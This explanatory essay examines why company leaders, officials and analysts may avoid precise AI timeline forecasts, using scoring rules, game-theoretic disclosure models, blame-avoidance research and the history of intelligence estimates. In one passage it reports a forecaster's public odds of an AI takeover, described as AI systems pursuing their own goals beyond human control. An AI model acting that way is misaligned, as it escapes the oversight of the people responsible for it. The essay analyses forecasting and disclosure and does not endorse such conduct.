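# Why decision-makers may not want precise AI timelines and capability forecasts

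## What a precise AI forecast says and what a vague one leaves out

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as the capacity to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other timelines concern narrower and more dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without human help. Company leaders, government officials and grant-makers have reason to care about these dates because safeguards take time to build and the ability may arrive first.

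People asked when advanced AI will arrive often say "soon" or "within a few years", partly because nobody knows. But a vague answer can also help someone avoid having to act on a forecast or being proved wrong in public. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what a precise answer would contain.

### The four parts of a forecast

A precise forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a test set in advance to decide whether the event happened. A forecast that lacks any of these is vague in the sense that nobody can score it afterwards.

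Two public statements from the autumn of 2026 each lack something a precise forecast would include. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected the capabilities of its systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. That statement gives a date but no event that an observer could look for. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as next year". That wording would fit arrival in either 2027 or 2060.

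The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, came closer to a precise forecast. Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), then described a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, with a person who wanted to stop them as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The warning specified an event and a deadline but gave the probability only as "high" until numbers followed about a week later. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the one-year figure, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds a three-year figure that holds if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Even these numbers can't be fully tested, because nobody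 has defined which steps would count as proactive, and the 50% no longer applies if the companies take them.

The table below sets out one belief, about AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers, in three versions.

| Statement | What a reader can check afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Powerful AI could come soon." | Nothing. Every outcome on every date fits. |
| "AI may well be able to do AI research by the end of 2028." | Only that the date has passed. Readers can still dispute what counts as doing research, and "may well" fits both success and failure. |
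| "There is a 30% probability that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will complete, without human help, at least 40 of 50 unpublished research projects that would each take an expert a month, as scored by a named outside evaluator." | Whether the evaluator reported 40 or more by that date. Over many such forecasts, whether events given 30% happen about 30% of the time. |

The wording of the event can matter more than any other part of a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. An official who hears only "human-level AI" could be off by 69 years because the phrase can describe either event.

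A precise forecast also needs a carefully defined test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs question writers to state the exact conditions of judgement, the date, and the source that will decide the matter. This is harder for AI because the measures change while a forecast is still running. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR has revised this measure. Among the seven systems with results on both versions, a system with twice another's score on the old version had about 2.3 times its score on the new one (plausible range 2.0 to 2.6). A forecast of "a one-month time horizon by 2028" could therefore succeed on one version and fail on the other. Scores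 also vary with the prompts, the computing budget and the choice of judge, so a careful criterion specifies all of these along with the version.

### Vagueness is different from uncertainty

A forecast of "30% by the end of 2028" is precise even though it expresses uncertainty. The person who makes it thinks the event will probably not happen by then, but sees a substantial chance that it will. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013), a study of intelligence analysis, argues that the purpose of the number is to make a belief clear, even if the basis for that belief is weak.

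They also describe a way to find the number when someone insists there isn't one. In an AI version, a questioner offers a company's head of safety a choice between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if the event happens by the end of 2028, and the second pays if a marble drawn at random from an urn of 30 red and 70 black turns out red. If the head of safety prefers the urn, they think the event is at most 30% likely. The questioner then changes the mix of marbles until the two bets look equally good. The share of red marbles at that point is the head of safety's probability for the event, so anyone who can choose between such bets already has a rough number.

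Ho, Budescu and colleagues noted in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) that people may avoid exact values because these can imply a false precision. The concern has some merit, since one "30%" may rest on years of data and another on a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser address it by separating likelihood from confidence. They recommend giving a single probability, then saying how far new information might move it. A range does not help with a choice that has to be made today. If 40% and 80% seem equally plausible, the decision-maker should act on 60%, just as someone drawing from one of two unmarked urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, has a 60% chance of red. The decision-maker does need to know whether the estimate is likely to change. An official who learns that next month's tests could move a 30% estimate to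 5% or to 70% has a reason to wait for them, provided the safeguard can wait as well.

### Forecasts, determinations and private numbers

A forecast is about the future, while a determination is an official finding about whether an AI system has already crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a policy, contract or law calls for action. For example, a company's safety committee makes a determination when it concludes that its newest model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI companies publish on how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them, rely largely on determinations. Sarma and colleagues favour the same approach for security policy, arguing that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists.

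A determination avoids arguments about dates, but it can come too late if the safeguard takes a long time to build. Suppose a company needs two years to secure its data centres against a foreign intelligence service. If it starts only when it finds that a model stored there is worth stealing, the model will be exposed for two years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in labour policy, where retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work before the first wave of layoffs. In both cases, starting early enough means relying on a forecast.

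Public and private forecasts can also differ in precision. A company can plan its budget around an exact internal estimate while its chief executive tells reporters "soon". Any outside forecast would be more precise if forecasters knew what share of AI research AI systems already carry out. The leading companies are best placed to measure this, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to disclose it because of competitors, regulators and their own reputations. Vague public wording is thus weak evidence of a vague private belief, since some decision-makers may very much want a precise forecast but not want anyone to know they have it.

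### Keeping score

Once the date has passed, anyone can score a precise forecast. The standard method comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to reward forecasters for stating what they actually thought. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 30% to an event that then happened scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had it not happened, the score would have been 0.3² = 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these figures.)

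Because the Brier score squares a forecast's error, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying the event is impossible.

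A single score says little about a forecaster's judgement. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (The Wall Street Journal, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recall a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down the Obama health care law. The court upheld the law, and a prominent columnist declared the market wrong, although it had given that outcome a 25% chance. Christiano's one-year figure has the same problem. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, his 10% will score 0.01 and a forecast of 0% will score 0, but that won't settle who had the better judgement. It takes roughly 340 settled questions for the gap between a forecaster who rightly says 70% and one who says 60% to reach two standard errors, the usual margin for ruling out luck. AGI will arrive at most once, so a track record in this field has to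 come from many smaller events with nearer dates. Forecasters who leave out the time frame or the likelihood never build a track record. Tetlock, in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), describes pundits who are skilled at "appearing to go out on a limb" while making no claim that anyone could check.

### What the number is for

Scoring helps people choose between forecasters. Someone who must decide whether to pay for protection needs a different piece of arithmetic, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain for users of weather forecasts. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event comes. Going without costs nothing if the event stays away and L if it arrives, so the expected loss is the probability times L. It pays to protect when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

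p > C / L

If safeguards cost 10 and prevent a loss of 100, the cut-off is 10%.

Now suppose an adviser tells two ministers that a dangerous AI capability is "possible" by the end of 2028. The first takes this as 5%, compares an expected loss of 5 with a cost of 10, and does nothing. The second takes it as 40%, compares 40 with 10, and pays. Both readings fall within the range of 0.1% to 45% that *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) lists for "it's a possibility", and both ministers reasoned correctly from what they heard. If the adviser meant 40%, the first minister has accepted an expected loss of 40 to save 10. If the adviser meant 5%, the second has spent 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, which is a much smaller mistake. Vague wording does no harm when every reasonable reading leads to the same decision, so an adviser who had said "almost certain" could have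 left out the number.

Decision-makers also have different cut-offs for acting, which is a reason to give them a probability rather than a yes or no. Palmer and Richardson compared the two using forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, across Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, a yes or no from a single best-guess forecast was worth no more than knowing how often such rain usually falls. Probabilities were useful to a much wider range of users.

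In this rule, L is the loss that protection *prevents*, so if the safeguards would avert only half the damage, the cut-off in the example rises to 20%. The probability of the event alone doesn't show how much protection would help. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given policy would change the odds. The rule also has a political complication. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* values the villagers' time in Aesop's fable at $60 and the sheep at $600, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, and the villagers would stop coming. A minister who acts on every 10% risk may likewise lose the public's trust, even if each decision is right. In the paper's simplest model, people are more likely to obey warnings when false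 alarms are rarer, and the best threshold for warning rises to about 58% even when protection costs almost nothing.

Decision-makers would use a probability in different ways. A company leader decides when to start building security and how many staff and computers to move from making models stronger to making them safe. If the forecast gives a 5% chance by the end of 2028, a small team might be enough, but at 40% a two-year security project has to begin now. A minister may have to decide whether to bring a bill to parliament this session or wait, and whether the government needs its own testers before the next generation of models. Grant-makers choose between doctoral fellowships that take five years to produce results and projects that finish in one, and a high probability of an early date weakens the case for the fellowships.

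Other choices barely depend on the date. Sarma and colleagues argue that technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these with policies that make sense on only one timeline. Strict safety rules in the near term assume an early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes a late one. When no forecast is stated, these assumptions are hidden. An official who postpones the safety rules is acting as though the probability of an early arrival were below the cut-off, even if nobody in the ministry has written down a probability.

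## How vagueness can serve the person who has to decide

Stating the probability behind a decision helps other people judge the decision, but it may not help the person who has to decide. A decision-maker who publishes a number can be obliged to act on it, and critics can later quote it as a mistake. Even if the number stays private, the decision-maker can no longer claim not to have known. It is also harder to reassure a regulator and excite an investor when both have read the same figure.

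### A leader's own arithmetic

Suppose a leader already has a precise forecast and is deciding whether to publish it. Publishing is in the leader's interest when

V > qB + tK

Here V is the value of publication to the leader, for instance in credibility with staff; q is the chance that people judge the forecast wrong, and B is the blame that follows if they do; t is the chance that the number triggers a duty, such as delaying a product, and K is the burden of that duty. The inequality is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

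Suppose V = 10, q = 0.4, B = 10, t = 0.3 and K = 40. The expected blame (qB) is 4 and the expected burden of the duty (tK) is 12, so the leader compares a benefit of 10 with a total burden of 16 and stays vague. The leader would still say "soon" even if the forecast would save the public 1,000, because the comparison leaves out the forecast's value to everyone else.

In this example, the duty deters the leader more than the blame does. If the public forgave every mistaken forecast, the leader would still face a cost of 12 and stay vague. If t fell to 0.1, the total cost would be 8 and the leader would publish. A pundit whose forecasts trigger no duties faces only the blame.

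A good forecast can also attract blame. People who read anything below 50% as "no" will call a 40% forecast wrong whenever the event happens, which is 40% of the time if the forecaster has the odds exactly right. Saying "it's possible" would help the forecaster avoid this blame, but announcing 5% would not, because the event would still happen just as often.

The calculation so far leaves out the harm vagueness can do to the leader if outsiders grow suspicious or ask later why nobody warned them. If that harm is S, the leader publishes when V + S is greater than qB + tK. In the example, S would have to exceed 6 for the leader to publish.

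### Avoiding a duty by talking loosely

A company that wants to avoid a duty could publish a precise number that is too low. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why listeners would learn to discount that number, and why only vague statements might remain believable. The paper studies what economists now call cheap talk, in which one side has private information and can say anything without penalty, and the other side listens and acts.

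Suppose the risk from a company's next AI system is a number r, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The company knows r, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal r, while the company wants it to equal r − 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

A company would not report its exact risk honestly. If the regulator believed every number, a company with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 back, and the company would respond by understating its risk further.

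Now suppose the company says only "lower risk" or "higher risk", with a cut-off at c. A regulator who hears "lower risk" knows that r lies between 0 and c, and sets strictness at the middle of that range, c/2. On hearing "higher risk", the regulator sets (1 + c)/2. For the company to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when its risk is exactly c. Its preferred strictness, c − 0.1, must then lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

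c − 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2

This gives c = 0.7. The regulator sets 0.35 after "lower risk" and 0.85 after "higher risk". A company at the cut-off wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each.

A third message would not work. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule that the widths of neighbouring ranges must differ by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, but a width cannot be negative. With two messages and a bias of b, the cut-off is 0.5 + 2b. It reaches 1 when b is 0.25, so at that bias or above the regulator learns nothing from the company's message and always sets strictness at 0.5.

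In this model, a reassuring message is vaguer than an alarming one. "Lower risk" covers the bottom seven-tenths of the scale, while "higher risk" covers only the top three-tenths. The regulator can believe a "higher risk" message because the company would rather not send it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, compares messages like these to a manager saying "the project is going well" without giving details.

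The company stays vague because the regulator would not believe anything more exact, and on average it loses from this. Its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could guarantee that it always told the truth. The company can gain from vagueness, however, if the regulator can only allow or block a system. Smith works through a case of this kind. With the numbers used here, a fully informed regulator would block every system with a risk above 0.5, while the company prefers a block only above 0.6. The company can therefore say "safe" for everything below 0.6, and the regulator will allow those systems because their average risk is 0.3. Systems with a risk between 0.5 and 0.6 then reach the market, although a fully informed regulator would have blocked them.

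The model fits an executive's offhand "soon" fairly well. It fits AI less well because it assumes that the company knows its risk exactly and that the regulator knows the size of the company's bias. It also assumes that lying carries no penalty, whereas a company that misleads people may lose their trust or face a lawsuit that quotes its statements. A resolution criterion adds little to the penalty for lying in a single forecast, because one outcome can't show whether a company that announced 10% really believed 40%. A company may therefore face almost no penalty for misstating one precise probability about AGI.

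A regulator could compare what several companies tell it. In principle, it can get the truth out of two companies by threatening to assume something bad for both whenever their reports differ. But Wolitzky (2024) warns in *Cheap Talk* that this fails to produce full honesty on a single question if the companies are strongly biased and each is sometimes mistaken. AI companies do disagree honestly about timelines, so a regulator who punished every disagreement would often punish companies for being honest.

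### Why silence should give a company away

An auditor could check some information, such as what a company's internal forecast contained on a given date or what a safety test found. The company can then withhold that information but can't lie about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under these conditions all the information should end up being disclosed.

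Suppose each company has an audited estimate of the chance that its safeguards will be ready before a dangerous capability arrives. The estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders judge a silent company by the average of all the silent ones. If only companies above 0.8 publish, the silent average is 0.4. Every company between 0.4 and 0.8 then looks worse than it is, so it publishes too. The silent average falls to 0.2, companies above 0.2 publish, and so on until only a company with an estimate of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it makes S large in the leader's inequality.

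A cost of publishing can stop the process. If publishing costs every company 0.1 on the same scale, companies below 0.2 stay silent, because a company at exactly 0.2 would get 0.1 after the cost, the same as the average of the silent companies. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst information. With AI forecasts, the companies with the most to hide would probably face the highest cost, because a worrying forecast is more likely to trigger a duty than a comforting one.

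Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, found another obstacle in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether a company has any information to disclose, and a company without a forecast can't easily prove that it has none. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the point T below which informed companies stay silent. If p is the chance that a company has no forecast, and the estimates are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, it becomes

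p(½ − T) = (1 − p)T²/2

When a quarter of companies have no forecast (p = 0.25), the cut-off T below which the others hide theirs is one third. Half of all companies are then silent, a quarter because they have no forecast and another quarter because their forecast is below the cut-off. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at one third. This undervalues companies with no forecast, which are worth one half on average, and overvalues those hiding one, which are worth one sixth on average. If p rises to 0.5, the cut-off rises to about 0.41.

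An AI company therefore benefits from a reputation for not making forecasts. Saying "Nobody can predict this" may be sincere, but it also raises p and makes silence look more innocent. Sometimes a company later reveals that it had a forecast. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers a case in which investors learn bad news on their own, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. The release proves that the managers had been withholding information. Similarly, if a leaked test caused alarm and an AI company responded with a calmer forecast dated six months earlier, the date would show that the company had the forecast all along.

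Showing one piece of evidence also doesn't prove that there is no more. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence the sender holds. A company can show an auditor one reassuring forecast without proving that its staff never wrote a gloomier one. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes how AI suppliers can similarly advertise favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks.

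Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), cited by Smith, found that managers at ordinary companies sometimes refuse to answer conference-call questions that ask for amounts of money, places or times. The researchers attribute the refusals to a wish to protect commercially valuable information. But managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued if they stay quiet.

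Unravelling applies poorly to AI forecasts for two reasons. First, an auditor can confirm that a document gives a figure of 30%, but not that 30% is a sensible estimate or that the chief executive believes it. Second, unravelling requires everyone to agree on which forecasts are good news. An early date for AGI may please investors and alarm a safety regulator, so an outsider who assumes the worst about a silent company must first decide whether an early or a late date is worse.

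### Avoiding blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Such a politician would find safeguards against AI hard to support, since the losses they impose are visible immediately and few people will thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

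This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how vague advice changes the minister's position, starting with the case where the advice is precise. An adviser privately puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, and safeguards would prevent it. If the minister pays for the safeguards, there is a 90% chance that they turn out to have been unnecessary, and the blame for waste is 10, so the expected blame is 9. If the minister does nothing, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and the blame for having ignored a written 10% warning is 200. The expected blame is then 20, so the minister pays for the safeguards.

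Now suppose the adviser writes only that a disaster is "possible", although the risk to the public is still 10%. If a disaster happens, the minister can say that the advice gave no clear reason to spend the money, and the blame falls from 200 to 50. Doing nothing now has an expected blame of 5, compared with 9 for acting, so the minister does nothing. This leaves the minister better off than the precise warning did, so it makes sense for the minister to prefer advisers who write "possible".

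The result depends on how far vague advice protects people afterwards, and the evidence on that is thin. In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, a review of experiments on people who avoid information, Grossman and Hua (2025) cite work by Bartling, Engl and Weber showing that ignorance can still shield someone from blame. How well it does so may depend on how onlookers assign responsibility. A laboratory game also differs greatly from a public inquiry with access to ministry emails.

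Blame avoidance can also favour precision. One strategy on Weaver's list is for politicians to limit their own discretion, so that an unpopular result follows from a rule rather than from their own choice. A minister who expects to be unpopular for delaying an AI system might welcome a law that imposes the delay once a stated capability threshold is crossed. The minister can then say that the law required the delay, which is a good defence and works best if the threshold is exact.

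Weaver wrote about elected politicians, and his theory of blame avoidance may fit people in AI companies less well, because their audience includes employees and researchers, some of whom admire frank warnings. Paul Christiano gave public odds of an AI takeover just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is hard to explain if decision-makers always put avoiding blame first.

### Choosing not to know

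A leader can also choose never to ask for a number, and so have none to hide. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested a simple form of this choice in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One participant, called the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see both people's payments, 74% gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

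The researchers then hid the stranger's payments from another group. The dictators still knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but there was an even chance that the stranger's payments had been swapped, which would make A better for both people. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among the pairs whose interests did conflict, the share choosing B fell to 37%. In those pairs, every dictator who hadn't looked chose A, while three-quarters of those who had looked chose B. The researchers concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

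Some dictators may have stayed ignorant only because they were too lazy to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this by making dictators open one of two folders, marked "reveal" or "do not reveal", so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also made the choices anonymous to the experimenters. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of dictators chose not to know. The exact figures are unreliable because the study had only 54 students, half of them dictators, but the earlier pattern still appeared.

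*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it. The original experiment had found a larger drop of 37 points.

How often people stay ignorant depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua report rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, the rate dropped sharply when people had to make an active choice, and dropped further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Some people may not have been paying attention. The AEA RCT Registry, a catalogue of economics experiments, describes a study by Lind and colleagues with a very similar design in which 78% of dictators looked at the information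 and selfish choices did not rise significantly.

Leaders of an AI company can do the equivalent of leaving the button alone by never asking staff when a model might be able to help make a weapon. The effect of defaults suggests that leaders would avoid such a forecast less if their safety team sent it every quarter than if they had to request it. Written records are another reason not to ask. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without rules requiring documentation, developers have an incentive to suppress records of danger, and gives the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible liability in a design.

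The comparison has limits. Unlike the button, which gave a free and certain answer, an AI forecast costs money and leaves plenty of doubt. The dictators also lost nothing by staying ignorant, whereas a company that doesn't know what its models will soon be able to do will plan its products and computing budget badly. If leaders do avoid knowledge, they will probably forecast commercially useful abilities carefully and dangerous ones carelessly, because other people bear most of the harm from those. An organisation also differs from a single person in that its staff may have an estimate that the chief executive has taken care not to see.

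### Saying different things to different audiences

A company may want investors to think that its AI will soon be very powerful and regulators to think that it won't. Wolitzky notes that having these two audiences can make the company's statements more honest if it has to speak to both in public, a result that goes back to Farrell and Gibbons (1989).

Let r now stand for how powerful the company's next system will be, and y for what both audiences believe after hearing a public statement. The company wants regulators to believe r − 0.1 and investors to believe r + 0.1. If it cares equally about both, its total loss is

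(y − r + 0.1)² + (y − r − 0.1)² = 2(y − r)² + 0.02

This is smallest when y equals r, so the company does best by telling the truth. In separate private meetings, each audience could believe at most a two-way message such as "lower" or "higher". But if investors mattered three times as much as regulators, a net pull of 0.05 towards exaggeration would remain, and even a public statement could convey at most three levels.

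In a model by Gigler (1994), which Smith's lectures also cover, a company speaks to investors and a competitor. News of high demand raises the share price but encourages the competitor to produce more. The company can't say anything believable to either of them in private. It can inform both in public, but only by giving a range rather than an exact figure.

In these models, everyone interprets a message in the same way, so they leave out the simplest use of vague language, which is to let different listeners hear different things. The two ministers, for example, took "possible" to mean 5% and 40%. When a company says "powerful AI could come soon", an investor may take that to mean two years and buy shares, while an official takes it to mean ten and postpones a bill. The company has told neither of them anything false. If it had published "30% by the end of 2028", it would have lost one of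 those reactions, unless it could offer a different number in a private briefing.

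## Intelligence agencies: what happens when analysts give numbers

Intelligence analysts, like the leaders of AI companies, can call a future event "possible" or give it a 30% chance. They have argued about which to do for 75 years, and researchers have tested both kinds of answer on working officials. The results help show whether vague wording protects people from blame, and whether numbers would mislead readers, as analysts who avoid them claim.

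### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent of the CIA's Board of National Estimates what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

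No attack came in 1951. If the board members had written down their numbers, the member who estimated 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and the member who estimated 80% a score of 0.64. Instead they all approved the same words, so nobody could tell afterwards whose judgment had been better.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases, but cut the number to five after deciding that the evidence rarely supported such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

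Some colleagues liked the table, some laughed at it, and some never looked at it. Kent called the most determined opponents "poets". One of them said that artificial definitions gave language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which hint at the odds when an analyst lacks the evidence to write "probably". They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word. Rank was also a problem, because no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written in was against the rules.

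Kent suspected that analysts also had a less respectable motive. Faced with a hard estimate, they looked for wording that sounded definite but that, as he put it, "absolves us completely of the responsibility". Kent was on one side of the dispute, but his charge is more believable because he included himself in it. The officials who read the estimates, by contrast, wanted a figure even when analysts said that one was impossible to give. Kent wrote that these officials asked what the analysts were paid for or threatened to get the figure elsewhere.

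Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, approved the landing, and later resented not having had a clearer warning.

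### A trial with percentages

In the 1970s, the demand for numbers came from senior Pentagon officials. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth repeatedly complained about phrases such as "it is believed". In January 1976, the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began adding percentages to some of its reports, and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources.

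The DIA then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, which made them trust the agency's judgments more, but few liked the letters. That July the agency dropped the letters and began giving a percentage for every major judgment in one of its main series of reports. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer.

Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but thinks the main reason was that its sponsors left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and the DIA's director seven months later. Some analysts had also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look like a measurement. One who had worked on the reports blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track which judgments proved right. Few other readers seem to have missed the numbers. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study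 cited the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow.

This history doesn't fit well with the idea that decision-makers avoid precision, because a decision-maker had asked for the numbers. But asking for precision about Soviet forces is easier than asking for it about the likely results of one's own policy. The DIA later turned against percentages, and a 2015 memorandum quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* states that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

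### The American and British standards

All US intelligence agencies now share a vocabulary for likelihood, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to choose from seven terms, each with a range of probabilities. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. British agencies use a similar scale, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

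| US term | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

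An American analyst who thinks an event has a 42% chance must call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same belief would call it "a realistic possibility". A minister who read both reports could easily think the two countries disagreed.

The ranges also matter when an unlikely event could do great harm. If safeguards are worth buying at any risk above 10%, a decision-maker who is told the event is "very unlikely" can't tell whether to buy them, because the American range for that term runs from 5% to 20%. The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more exact than it is.

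Directive 203 tells analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an event as precisely as they can, and not to avoid hard judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who follows it will give most of what a precise forecast contains, but with a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### How much accuracy the words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are reduced to such ranges. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The data covered 888,328 forecasts, all given as percentages, by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

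The researchers made these forecasts vaguer by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and rounding each forecast to the midpoint of its band. Two bands stood for phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not, so every forecast above 50% became 75%. Three bands stood for low, moderate and high confidence. The researchers also tried seven equal bands and the seven unequal ones in Directive 203. They then compared Brier scores before and after rounding.

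Two-band language worsens expected scores most for forecasters who have good reason to be nearly certain. If a forecaster is right to say 95%, the formula from the first section gives an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Rounding the forecast to 75% adds the square of the 0.20 error, or 0.04, so the score becomes 0.0875, which is 84% worse. For a forecaster who is right to say 60%, the same rounding raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.2625, which is only about 9% worse.

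The table gives the median loss of accuracy across the questions.

| Forecasters | Directive 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
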